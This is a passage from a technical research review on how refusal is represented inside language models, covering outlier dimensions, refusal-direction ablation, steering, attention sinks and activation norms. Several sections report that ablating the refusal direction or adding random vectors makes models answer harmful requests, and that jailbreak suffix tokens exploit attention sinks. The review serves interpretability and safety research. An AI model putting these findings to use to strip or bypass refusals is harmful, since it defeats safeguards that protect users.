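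Another result from Kovaleva and colleagues also suggests that the information is replaceable. Disabling both of BERT's outliers after fine-tuning lowered its score on a sentence-similarity test by 44.1 points. When they disabled the same outliers before fine-tuning, so that the model could adjust, the score fell by only 1.6 points.

None of these experiments measured refusal. If they carry over to chat models, deleting the outliers should mostly produce bad text, not harmful answers.

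### How many directions the decision token uses

The participation ratio estimates how many directions a set of activations really occupies. It combines the variances $\lambda_i$ of the activations' principal components:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Ten directions with equal variance give a participation ratio of 10. If one of the ten holds 90% of the variance and the others split the rest evenly, the ratio falls to about 1.2. The formula also implies that no direction, and so no single coordinate, can hold a larger share of the variance than $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$.

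*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured this ratio in four open models, using 240 texts for each (128 for GPT-OSS). Its companion paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), uses the result to study what refusal responds to. In the table, "content" means the tokens of the request itself, and the standardized values come from rescaling every coordinate to the same spread.

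| Model | Largest coordinate's share of variance, content | PR at decision token, raw | PR at decision token, standardized | PR at last content token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.4% | 14.7 | 20.3 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 8.6 | 13.5 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 10.2 | 14.2 | 97.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70% | 9.4 | 12.8 | not measured |

Activations at the decision token occupy roughly 9 to 15 effective dimensions in all four models, out of thousands of coordinates. Shuffling each coordinate's values independently across texts, which keeps the outliers but destroys correlations between coordinates, would make the number of effective dimensions 12 to 25 times higher. The narrowness therefore comes from coordinates that vary together. It also appears in OLMo-3, which has no significant outlier. Some narrowness is expected because the decision token is the same in every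 prompt, so its activations differ only in the information attention has added.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the outlier appears at the content tokens but not at the decision token. The direct evidence comes from Llama-3.1, with OLMo-3 as a cross-check. For Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, the limit above gives a partial answer. At Qwen's decision token, a participation ratio of 8.6 means no coordinate can account for more than 34% of the variance, compared with 59% for the outlier elsewhere. For GPT-OSS, the share falls from 70% to at most 33%. The outlier therefore cannot account for most of the variance at either model's decision token, though it could still be the most variable coordinate there.

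However, the split between content tokens and the decision token may be too simple. With a ratio of 42.4 at Qwen's last content token, no coordinate can have more than 15% of the variance, far below 59%. In the sample where the outlier was prominent, the ratio was only 1.0 for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama. A ratio of 1.5 requires one direction with at least two-thirds of the variance, but Llama's largest coordinate had only 32%, so other coordinates must have varied with it. The most likely explanation is that a few tokens in that sample, such as the first, had extreme values in several coordinates at once.

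The participation ratio ignores a coordinate that is always 64 at the decision token, because it has no variance, but a value that large would still affect normalization. These measurements therefore make it unlikely that the outlier distinguishes refused requests from answered ones in Llama-3.1, but they do not show that the model would still refuse if the outlier were changed.

The participation ratio does not directly measure how many directions control refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found that one dimension was enough to steer refusals that come from safety training, and several distinct directions worked about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even five-dimensional subspaces did not reliably capture everything that could be steered.

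The narrow channel matters more for the region hypothesis. A random vector with 4,096 coordinates has only about 0.4% of its squared length within any given set of 15 directions. Adding one at the decision token therefore moves the activation almost entirely in directions outside the space it normally occupies and barely changes its component along the refusal direction. If refusal depended only on the raw value of that component, adding the vector should have little effect at that token.

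### Standardization and its limits

The usual remedy for outliers is standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean $\mu_i$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Every coordinate then has the same spread, so none can dominate a cosine just because it is large. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosine similarity matched human judgments of word similarity more closely after this step. Other researchers only center their data. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) do this before computing every measure they report in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. Centering removes a constant offset but not a large variance.

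Standardizing changes what a direction means, so a direction found in standardized coordinates needs converting before use in the model. *EmoRSS* (2026), on refusals triggered by emotional language, trains a linear classifier for refusal on standardized activations. If the classifier's weights are $\beta$ and $S$ is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations, its score is

$$\beta^\top z = \beta^\top S^{-1}(x-\mu) = (S^{-1}\beta)^\top (x - \mu)$$

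The corresponding direction in the model's own coordinates is $S^{-1}\beta$, which gives an outlier dimension with a standard deviation of 64 only 1/64 of its standardized weight. Displacements are instead multiplied by $S$, so moving by $\beta$ in standardized coordinates means moving by $S\beta$ in the original ones, mostly along the outlier dimensions. In a strongly anisotropic model, the direction that best detects refusal can therefore differ greatly from the direction in which activations move.

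One way to test whether two directions are related is to compare their cosine with the cosines of random directions that follow the activations' own pattern of variance. Reblitz-Richardson reports that in Qwen2.5 nearly all such random directions point along the outlier dimension. This raised the baseline to 0.995, too high for any real relationship to stand out. Standardizing the activations raised their participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama, which made comparisons possible again.

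But standardization also removes differences in scale between coordinates that may be real. In another test, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of the refusal direction lay within a set of directions for moral content. After standardization, the result was 0.20, above the controls at 0.10. With the dominant coordinates removed instead, it was 0.21, below the controls at 0.45 to 0.55. The two methods support opposite conclusions. When that happens, the paper recommends measuring at another token or with another prompt format.

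A narrow channel causes a similar problem even without outliers. In a channel of about 15 effective dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.26$, compared with 0.016 in the full space of 4,096. At OLMo-3's decision token, the direction for refusing and the direction for judging a scenario morally wrong had a cosine of 0.10. The companion paper interprets this as active separation, but two unrelated directions in a channel this narrow would have a cosine that small about 30% of the time. The result rules out a strong link between the two directions but doesn't establish active separation.

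### Refusal and the high-variance directions

If refusal relied on the outlier dimensions, the refusal direction should have high variance. Reblitz-Richardson found the reverse in OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS, where its variance ranked in the lowest tenth of a set of random directions. But a low rank is easy to get in this comparison, because the random directions followed the activations' own pattern of variance. The average variance along such a direction is the total variance divided by the participation ratio, while along a direction picked without regard to the data it is the total divided by the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates and a participation ratio of 14.7, the first average is about 280 times the second, so almost any direction picked without regard to the data would also rank in the lowest tenth.

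Other directions derived from data make a better comparison. In OLMo-3, three directions for moral content ranked at the 16th, 36th and 59th percentiles, and the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the base model, before any safety training, ranked at the 37th. The refusal direction in the trained model ranks lower than all four, although the moral directions come from content tokens, where variance is distributed differently.

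An intervention in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 matched pairs of OLMo-3 requests, one acceptable and one not, and transferred parts of the activations from one request to the other. Transferring only the moral-content direction with the most variance reproduced 3% of the effect that a full transfer had on refusal. Extending the transfer to 16 moral-content directions reproduced 24%, while a single direction for harm reproduced 33%. In Llama-3.1, by contrast, moral content at a comparable layer reproduced 85% of the effect. How much variance a direction has is therefore a poor guide to how much refusal depends on it, at least in OLMo-3, the only model in which Reblitz-Richardson ran the full series.

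A further test in OLMo-3 fits poorly with the simplest form of the direction hypothesis. Removing the refusal direction after layer 16, at every token, raised the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 62% to 78%. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. The new replies were coherent, and removing any of five random directions instead changed no decisions. Removing the refusal direction from the model's weights, and so from every layer, did eliminate refusals on another set of prompts. These results suggest that the direction matters to OLMo-3's decision to refuse, but that later layers can restore refusal when the direction is removed at only one point.

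Adding random directions had much larger effects than removing them. In Llama-3.1-8B, Reblitz-Richardson added each of 20 random vectors to activations at layer 12 and counted how many of 100 replies reversed. For random vectors near the top of the range, 61% of replies reversed when the vector was half as long as the activation, and 83% when it was the same length. Adding the harm direction at the same two lengths reversed none and pushed replies toward the safe side. Removing a random direction changes almost nothing because an activation has, on average, only a tiny component along it, whereas the added vectors were at least half as long as the activation.

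All of this evidence comes from one researcher's work on four models. Most of the measurement problems that Reblitz-Richardson describes appeared in only one or two of those models, and the causal results for GPT-OSS are based on 7 to 10 requests per condition.

### Does refusal use only half the coordinates?

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, examined which attention and MLP blocks build the refusal direction and which coordinates carry it. They studied Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-Mini and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small-3.2. In each model, they took the direction as the difference in means at the decision token, from the layer where ablating it raised harmful compliance most. They then ablated the direction from the outputs of individual earlier blocks, and dropped blocks from this set one at a time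 as long as the effect persisted.

Ablating a selected 28% to 48% of the earlier blocks reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect of ablating the whole stream at the chosen layer. Ablating only the remaining blocks led to harmful compliance of 1.6% in Gemma and 3.3% in Phi, but 17.8% in Mistral and 34.6% in Qwen, so Mistral and Qwen seem to build refusal more redundantly. Ablating only the selected blocks also did less damage to other abilities, lowering Phi-4-Mini's score on the knowledge test MMLU by 2.0 points, compared with 22.4 points for ablating every earlier block. Attention blocks made the largest single contributions. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that attention supplies the harm signal, since the chosen layers come before the late MLP blocks that turn that signal into refusing words.

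The second claim is that refusal also occupies only about half the coordinates. Siu and colleagues found that the largest 51% to 54% of the refusal direction's coordinates held 95% of its squared length. Ablating only those coordinates, and only in the selected blocks, kept 86% to 99% of the full effect. They interpret this as evidence that refusal aligns with particular coordinate axes.

A vector with no structure at all would give nearly the same figure. Suppose every coordinate of a vector comes from the same Gaussian distribution. The coordinates with absolute value below $t$ hold a share of the squared length equal to

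$$\int_{-t}^{t} z^2 \,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz$$

This share reaches 5% at $t \approx 0.593$, and about 55% of the coordinates are larger than that. The largest 55% of a random direction's coordinates therefore hold 95% of its squared length, compared with 51% to 54% for the refusal direction, which is barely sparser than chance. Siu and colleagues describe the refusal direction's values as roughly Gaussian with heavy tails, which would account for the small difference. They also report that about 10% of the coordinates retained up to half of the steering effect, and in a random vector the largest 12% of coordinates hold half of the squared length.

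Their two control experiments don't support the claim either. In the first, they ablated using only the smallest 46% to 60% of the coordinates, and at most 15% of the effect remained. But those coordinates hold only 5% to 10% of the direction's squared length, so this ablation removes very little of the refusal component and would fail for a random direction too.

In the second control, they rotated the refusal direction at random, kept the same number of its largest coordinates and left the activations unrotated. The effect fell to between 0.6% and 11.2% of its original size. But in a space this large, a random rotation makes a vector almost perpendicular to the original, so the experiment replaces the refusal direction with an irrelevant one. Ablating an irrelevant direction has almost no effect, with or without all its coordinates, as Reblitz-Richardson's five random directions showed.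 The small effects left in Mistral and Qwen may come from requests that those models answer without any intervention.

A valid test would rotate the activations and the direction together, which changes the axes but preserves the relationship between the two. By the Gaussian calculation, about 55% of the new coordinates would again hold 95% of the squared length, and ablation restricted to them should work nearly as well. If it did, the apparent sparsity would not be specific to the model's own coordinates. Siu and colleagues' finding about blocks does not depend on this argument.

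### Whether the largest coordinates coincide

Siu and colleagues found a few unusually large coordinates in each refusal direction, from one in Phi-4-Mini to eight in Qwen3-4B. These could be the model's outlier dimensions. If so, disturbing the outliers would directly change the activation's component along the refusal direction.

No one appears to have reported whether the refusal direction's large coordinates coincide with the activations' outlier coordinates. Siu and colleagues don't compare the two. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the outlier coordinates in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B but doesn't give the refusal direction's values at those coordinates. The two studies have no model in common, so combining their results can't answer the question.

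A match could also arise from sampling error alone, which can give a highly variable coordinate a large value in the difference in means. Recomputing the direction from separate sets of prompts would show whether the value is stable. Ablating the direction with and without that coordinate would then show whether refusal depends on it.

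## Attention sinks and massive activations

Outlier dimensions reach their most extreme values at a few tokens, usually including the first token of the prompt. At these tokens, a few coordinates can have values thousands of times larger than the rest, called massive activations. These tokens are often also attention sinks. All later tokens, including the decision token, can attend to them, so refusal could depend on them even if they carry no information about the request.

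### How a massive activation arises

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. The first token starts with an activation of ordinary size. Then one or two early blocks, usually MLPs, add extreme values to a few coordinates. The residual stream carries these values through the middle layers, where most blocks add amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel the extreme values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 2 of 32 creates the massive activation and the one in layer 31 removes it.

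The MLPs in these models multiply two projections of their input. For the affected coordinates, the two projections are nearly parallel, so the product is close to a square. If $\tilde{x}$ is the normalized activation, $s$ a "trigger" direction of length 1 and $\lambda_k$ a large constant, the MLP adds roughly this amount to coordinate $k$:

$$\lambda_k \,(s \cdot \tilde{x})^2$$

With 4,096 coordinates, a normalized activation has length 64 (ignoring the learned gains). Its squared component along $s$ averages 1 if the activation points in a random direction, but is 32², or 1,024, if its cosine with $s$ is 0.5. The affected coordinates share almost the same trigger direction, so they grow together in nearly fixed proportions.

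The first token reaches the trigger direction because it can attend only to itself. Each attention block therefore applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. Its position matters far more than its meaning. In each of seven models, at least 98% of vocabulary tokens produced a massive activation in first position but rarely did so in later positions. Periods and newlines can reach the trigger direction in a similar way, because some early heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

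Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that massive activations emerge in a single layer. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's activation is comparable in size to those of other tokens until layer 7. There, the learned gains of the normalization step favor the first token, and the MLP amplifies its activation hundreds of times.

Sun and colleagues' results mostly agree, but they found two contributing blocks in Qwen2.5-7B. When they trained models with simple linear blocks or extra attention instead of the usual MLPs, the extreme values built up over several layers. Massive activations can therefore form gradually, although a sudden jump in one layer is typical of current designs.

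### How it becomes an attention sink

Normalization makes these tokens almost identical inputs to the next layer. Suppose an activation has two coordinates at 1,000 and 4,094 others with a standard deviation of 1. Its length is about 1,416, and RMSNorm divides every coordinate by about 22. The two large coordinates become about 45, and the others shrink to about 0.05. Two tokens with the same large coordinates and unrelated values elsewhere would have a cosine similarity of 0.998. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between such tokens approached 1 after the massive activation formed.

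An attention head compares a query vector $q$ from the current token with a key vector $k_j$ from each available token. It turns the results into weights $a_j$ and uses them to average the tokens' value vectors $v_j$:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}}}{\sum_m e^{q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h}}}, \qquad o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key. The weights always sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes sinks as places to put this unused attention. A token with a massive activation works well for this because its key is nearly the same in every prompt, so a head can learn queries that match it by default. Its value vector also tends to be small, so a head that gives it most of the weight adds little to the residual stream.

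Removing the sink increases the attention weight on every remaining token. If a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, deleting that token multiplies all the other weights by 10. A head that contributed almost nothing now adds a full-sized average of irrelevant tokens. MIT HAN Lab found that models produced gibberish in long conversations when software discarded the earliest tokens to save memory. Keeping the first four tokens allowed stable processing of more than 4 million tokens.

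### Removing one without the other

Massive activations and attention sinks usually appear together, but each can occur without the other. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changed one design choice at a time. In the table, the sink ratio measures how common sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
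| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalizes each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Squashes each coordinate separately instead of normalizing | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gates each head's output | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Trains only on predictions far into a text | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Normalizing each block's output prevents extreme values from building up in the residual stream, but the attention sinks remain. Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 produces far fewer sinks but much larger activations. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads attend to nearby text when distant text isn't useful.

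A gate multiplies a head's output by a number computed from the current activation, so it can switch the head off without a sink. Gates that didn't depend on the current activation left the sink ratio between 31% and 44%.

In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, however, Li (2026) clamped three massive-activation coordinates in an already trained model, Llama-3-8B, and the sink disappeared. A measure of how much a head's attention pattern can temporarily amplify differences between tokens rose from 1.4 to 7.4, so Li describes sinks as dampers. In GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm, the sink did not depend on the massive activations in this way.

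These findings are compatible. A model can learn to form sinks without massive activations, but Llama-3-8B learned to form them with massive activations and has no other way to form them when the massive activations are removed. Similarly, a model trained with sinks might stop refusing if the sinks were removed, even though it might have learned to refuse without them.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that sinks emerge during pre-training, when the model learns to predict text. Refusal training usually starts with a model that already has sinks, so it doesn't create them, but it may build on them.

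### Secondary sinks

Some tokens become sinks only in the middle of the network. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found these secondary sinks in several Qwen families, including QwQ, and in DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model. They found none in some other families, such as CodeLlama.

In DeepSeek-14B, tokens at positions such as 1,120 and 2,768 behaved normally until an MLP in layer 22 turned them toward the first token's direction and greatly increased their norms, making them secondary sinks. Secondary sinks lasted between 2 and 22 layers and drew less attention than the first token. They usually formed at tokens with little meaning. They appeared as the first token's sink weakened, which suggests that they compensate for the weakening. Training on large amounts of mathematics made them more common.

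A norm that would be highly unusual for an ordinary word is normal for the first token and, in some models, for a token in the middle of a long reasoning text. The typical range therefore consists of at least two separate regions. A test of the region hypothesis has to compare each activation with others of the same kind, because an average over all tokens would describe neither group well.

### How a sink could affect refusal

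Let $a_s$ be the weight that the decision token gives to the sink in one head, and let $\hat{a}_j$ be the weights of the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. The head's output is then

$$o = a_s v_s + (1-a_s)\sum_{j \ne s} \hat{a}_j v_j$$

The sink's value $v_s$ is nearly the same for every prompt, so it can't by itself indicate whether a request is harmful. But the factor $(1-a_s)$ controls how strongly the head passes on information from the request. If $a_s$ falls from 0.9 to 0.8, that information doubles in strength. Weng and colleagues found that attention supplies the harm signal that later MLP blocks turn into refusal. A stronger sink could therefore weaken this signal, while a weaker sink could strengthen it along with irrelevant information.

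Adding a vector to every token turns the sink's activation much less than an ordinary one. In the example above, an ordinary activation has length 64 and the sink's has length 1,416. A perpendicular vector of length 64 turns the ordinary activation by 45 degrees but the sink's by only 2.6 degrees. If the vector is added after the massive activation has formed, the sink's key barely changes, but the queries of other tokens can change substantially and may no longer match that key. This could contribute to the loss of refusal under random steering, but testing it would require separating changes in attention from changes in the information attention carries.

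### Steering with attention frozen

Cheng and colleagues ran that test on refusal vectors, though not on random ones, in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. For each new token, they first ran the model without steering and stored its attention weights. They then ran it with steering but forced it to use the stored weights, so the steering vector could still change what each token contributed, but not which tokens received attention.

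When Cheng and colleagues steered the models against refusal, the models normally answered 80% to 85% of 100 harmful prompts. They still answered 70% to 74% with attention weights frozen, but only 6% to 33% with value vectors frozen instead. Averaged over steering toward and away from refusal, freezing the attention weights reduced the steering effect by 8.83%, while freezing the value vectors reduced it by 64%.

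Refusal steering therefore doesn't need to move attention toward or away from a sink. But the frozen attention weights came from a normal run with intact sinks, so the experiment can't show whether the model would still refuse without them. The experiment also can't detect dependence on a sink that is equally strong with and without steering.

Steering can still disturb attention in ways that harm other abilities. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) finds that steering queries can draw attention away from tokens important for a task, and that the effect grows with steering strength. A query change affects the attention weights only if it raises some tokens' scores more than others, since an equal increase for every token cancels in the softmax. The finding is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' result, because a side effect on attention can damage performance without causing the change in refusal.

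### Experiments that link sinks to harmful answers

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, note that earlier work had connected sinks with security problems. The closest causal evidence on refusal comes from *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, which examines text that attackers append to harmful requests. Tokens in that text often become sinks. Amplifying their influence raised the rate of harmful compliance by up to 276%, and reducing their influence lowered the rate by up to 84%.

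These sinks differ from the one at the first token because they form in text that attackers chose for its effect on refusal. The paper attributes that effect to the sink tokens, which reduce the activations' alignment with the refusal direction layer by layer. This fits the direction hypothesis, with the sink as a route by which a harmful change reaches the residual stream, but it gives little reason to think that refusal depends on the ordinary first-token sink.

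Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, found a looser connection in models fine-tuned on harmful examples. They measured how much attention each head gives to the sink in two sets of texts, harmful requests with harmful answers and harmful requests with refusals. They call the difference between the two sink divergence:

$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusals})$$

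Under one existing defense, the number of heads with a positive difference rose from 553 to 580 as the share of harmful examples in fine-tuning rose from 0 to 50%. Liu and colleagues then added a penalty on positive differences during fine-tuning, which lowered the share of unsafe answers by an average of 5.46% to 11.42% compared with six other defenses.

The penalty may be a useful safeguard, but it isn't good evidence that sinks cause refusal. Harmful answers and refusals differ in wording and probably in length, both of which can affect attention to the sink. The penalty also changes the model's weights, which affects much more than its sinks. Liu and colleagues also disabled heads of each kind, but they contradict themselves about the result. They write in one passage that disabling heads with a positive difference increases harmfulness, and in others that it reduces harmfulness.

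### Refusal in models without ordinary sinks

Models without attention can also refuse requests. State-space models carry information along a text in a state they update at each token, so they have no attention weights and no attention sinks. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied one such model, Falcon-Mamba-7B. They took a refusal direction from a transformer and mapped it into Falcon-Mamba's activations. Removing the mapped direction made the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, while removing a random direction had a far smaller effect.

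They found weaker evidence of the same kind in RWKV-6, a recurrent model that also lacks attention. A model can therefore learn to refuse without attention sinks. But these models never had sinks, so the result doesn't show what would happen if someone removed the sink from a trained transformer. It also doesn't rule out a role for massive activations, which occur in the residual stream.

GPT-OSS-20B is a less clear case. OpenAI gave each attention head a learned sink, which is an extra term in the denominator of the attention formula that absorbs weight without belonging to any token. MIT HAN Lab links this design to its work on sinks. The model still refuses harmful requests, and Reblitz-Richardson found that these refusals respond to harm, as refusals do in OLMo-3.

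A model with learned sinks can therefore refuse, but comparing it with other models can't isolate the effect of the sinks. GPT-OSS reasons before answering, and Reblitz-Richardson found that this reasoning could change whether it refused. The model also differs from the others in its training and its mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. The learned term may not have completely replaced ordinary sinks either, since *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) measured and changed sink strength in the model.

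### An experiment that would isolate the sink

No published experiment appears to have changed the ordinary first-token sink in a chat model and counted refusals, though several studies have changed the sink and measured other outcomes. Shi and colleagues partly weakened sinks by masking coordinates that have large normalization gains. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, from 53.8 to 54.3.

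In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let the first token attend to the whole prompt at one layer, so that it carried information about the request. This weakened the sink, and Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy on four tests with images rose from 77.3% to 78.6%. A moderate change to the sink therefore needn't damage a model's other abilities, so it is practical to test how such a change affects refusal.

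The experiment would need to separate the massive activation from the attention it attracts. One way is to change each while holding the other fixed:

| Condition | Massive activation | Attention to first token |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | Normal | Normal |
| Clamp the massive coordinates | Reduced | Free to change |
| Clamp them and freeze attention weights | Reduced | Normal |
| Lower only the attention weight on the first token | Normal | Reduced |
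| Change random coordinates at the first token | Normal | Free to change |

Each change should be tested at several strengths, because removing the sink completely may produce gibberish. The random changes should disturb the model's output on harmless text as much as the changes to the sink do. *Before Attention Sinks Form* shows that such a comparison is possible. In GPT-OSS, a small change along a chosen direction altered sink strength on all 30 test prompts, but disturbed the output about as much as changes along random directions did. The prompts came from Wikipedia text, so the study did not test refusals.

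For each condition, researchers would count refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and coherent harmful answers. They would also measure perplexity and accuracy on ordinary tasks. If refusals and fluency fell together, the sink would be important to the model in general. If refusals fell but the model stayed fluent and accurate, and the random changes had no such effect, refusal would depend on the sink in particular.

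If weakening the sink reduces refusal, researchers could then test why by restoring the decision token's usual component along the refusal direction while keeping the sink weak. If refusal returned, the sink would matter because it helps produce that component, as the direction hypothesis predicts. If refusal stayed low, they could restore the activation's usual norm, and then the rest of its direction, to see which change brought refusal back.

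## What changing the length of an activation does

Restoring an activation's usual norm does not immediately affect the next layer, because normalization removes the length from that layer's input. If restoring the norm changes whether the model refuses, it must do so by changing how strongly later layers can alter the residual stream.

### Why a longer activation weakens later layers

Most current models use pre-normalization: they normalize the copy of the stream that each attention or MLP block reads and leave the stream itself alone. If $f_k$ is the vector that block $k$ writes, then

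$$x_{k+1} = x_k + f_k(x_k), \qquad f_k(cx) = f_k(x) \text{ for any } c > 0$$

Suppose an experimenter multiplies the stream by $c$ once, just before block $m$. Let $x'$ be the stream from then on, and let $y = x'/c$. At block $m$, $y$ equals the normal stream, and afterward

$$y_{k+1} = y_k + \frac{1}{c}\, f_k(y_k)$$

The final normalization also removes $c$, so the model's output depends only on $y$. Doubling the stream once therefore has the same effect on the model's output as halving the output of every later block. The first block after the change receives its usual input and adds its usual vector to the stream. The second block's input is different because that vector changes the direction of the doubled stream less than it normally would.

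If $c$ is very large, the remaining blocks have little effect, and the model predicts the next token from the stream as it stood at block $m$. If $c$ is very small, what the remaining blocks add far outweighs what was already in the stream.

No single block can detect an activation's length. Two blocks could detect it together if the first added a vector of fixed size and the second responded to how far that vector had turned the residual stream, but the second block would still be responding to direction. A change in refusal after scaling therefore would not show that the model uses length as a signal for refusal.

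The effect of changing an activation's length on refusal should depend on how much of the refusal component the model has already written. Weng and colleagues found that the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the refusal component that MLP blocks write in response to harm. Doubling the length of the residual stream just before those layers would halve the weight of their contribution and reduce the total by about a third, if the blocks wrote the same vectors as before. But late blocks also write components that favor other replies, and halving the weight of those too could leave the model's choice unchanged.

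### Length and angle when a vector is added

Adding a vector changes length and direction together. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation and $s$ times as long, the new length is $\sqrt{1+s^2}$ times the old one. Normalization then shrinks the original content to $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$ of its usual size in the next read:

| Length of added vector, relative to the activation | New length | Turn | Original content in the next read |
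|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 37° | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 63° | 0.45 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 76° | 0.24 |

The refusal component shrinks along with the rest of the original content. Rescaling the activation to its old length doesn't reverse the shrinkage, because the next block uses the same direction either way.

Rescaling does affect the balance with later writes. Let $L$ be the new length relative to the old, $v$ the added vector and $a$ a later write. Without rescaling, the stream becomes $x + v + a$, and $a$ has its usual weight relative to the original content $x$. With rescaling, it becomes

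$$\frac{x+v}{L} + a = \frac{1}{L}\,(x + v + La)$$

Restoring the norm after adding a vector is a second intervention with its own effects. At strength 2, it makes what later layers write count 2.24 times as much relative to both the original content and the added vector. This could help the model recover if those layers restore refusal, or disrupt it further if they amplify their response to the added vector.

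### Where the normalization sits

The original transformer used post-normalization, which normalizes the stream after each addition:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Norm}\big(x_k + f_k(x_k)\big)$$

Here a block reads the stream without normalizing it again, so doubling the stream immediately changes the block's input. The next normalization resets the length, so later writes keep their usual weight. Any lasting effect comes from the change in direction during that one step.

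Gemma 2 normalizes both before and after each attention and MLP block, as Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering*. It is sometimes called a post-norm model, but the second normalization rescales only the block's output before it is added to the residual stream, not the stream itself. Doubling the stream's length therefore still halves the relative weight of what later blocks add.

Keeping the norm constant matters more when steering the normalized copy of an activation that a block is about to read than when steering the residual stream. Vu and Nguyen steer the normalized copy, so nothing removes a change in length before the block uses it. If every token's copy were 2.24 times as long, queries and keys would both grow by that factor, and attention scores would grow about fivefold, making attention much more concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens.

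### Norms on ordinary prompts

Activation norms in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rise steeply near the output, and this growth can only come from what the blocks add to the residual stream. If the norm doubles over the last few layers, the total vector added by those layers must be at least as long as the residual stream was before them.

Activations grow longer in later layers, so a steering vector of fixed length turns them less. A perpendicular vector that turns an activation by 45 degrees at one layer turns it by 14 degrees at a later layer where activations are four times as long. Vu and Nguyen give this sensitivity to activation length as a reason to steer by angle.

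Within one layer, norms vary much less, provided one compares similar tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the standard deviation of the norm as a percentage of its mean, three-quarters of the way through each model, and averaged it over ten collections of text:

| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140% |
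| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 479% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 150% |

The last column is high mainly because it includes the first token, whose norm can be very large. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports similar figures for the last token of question-answer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, between 1.7% and 8.0% from the fourth layer on.

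A 25% increase in length is about three standard deviations at the last prompt token in Llama-3.1-8B, but only half a standard deviation in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma should therefore tolerate additions better if refusal or fluency depended on staying within the usual range of lengths, but Dang and Ngo found no sign of this. Adding a refusal-related vector made both Gemma 2 models produce repetitive text and score at or near zero on five ability tests. This could also have happened if the edit was larger relative to Gemma's norms.

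The similarity in norm between harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a geometric consequence for the refusal direction $r$, since

$$r \cdot (\mu_{\text{harmful}} + \mu_{\text{harmless}}) = \|\mu_{\text{harmful}}\|^2 - \|\mu_{\text{harmless}}\|^2$$

If the two averages are equally long, the right side is zero, and $r$ is perpendicular to their midpoint. The averages then differ only in direction. Aparin and Gaintseva's results for toxicity, the concept closest to refusal that they tested, also suggest that length carries little information. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a classifier given only the direction recognized toxic comments with 83.9% accuracy, and one given only the norm reached 53.1%.

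### Addition, ablation and rotation

The three usual ways of editing the refusal component affect length differently:

| Operation | New squared length | Direction after normalization |
|---|---|---|
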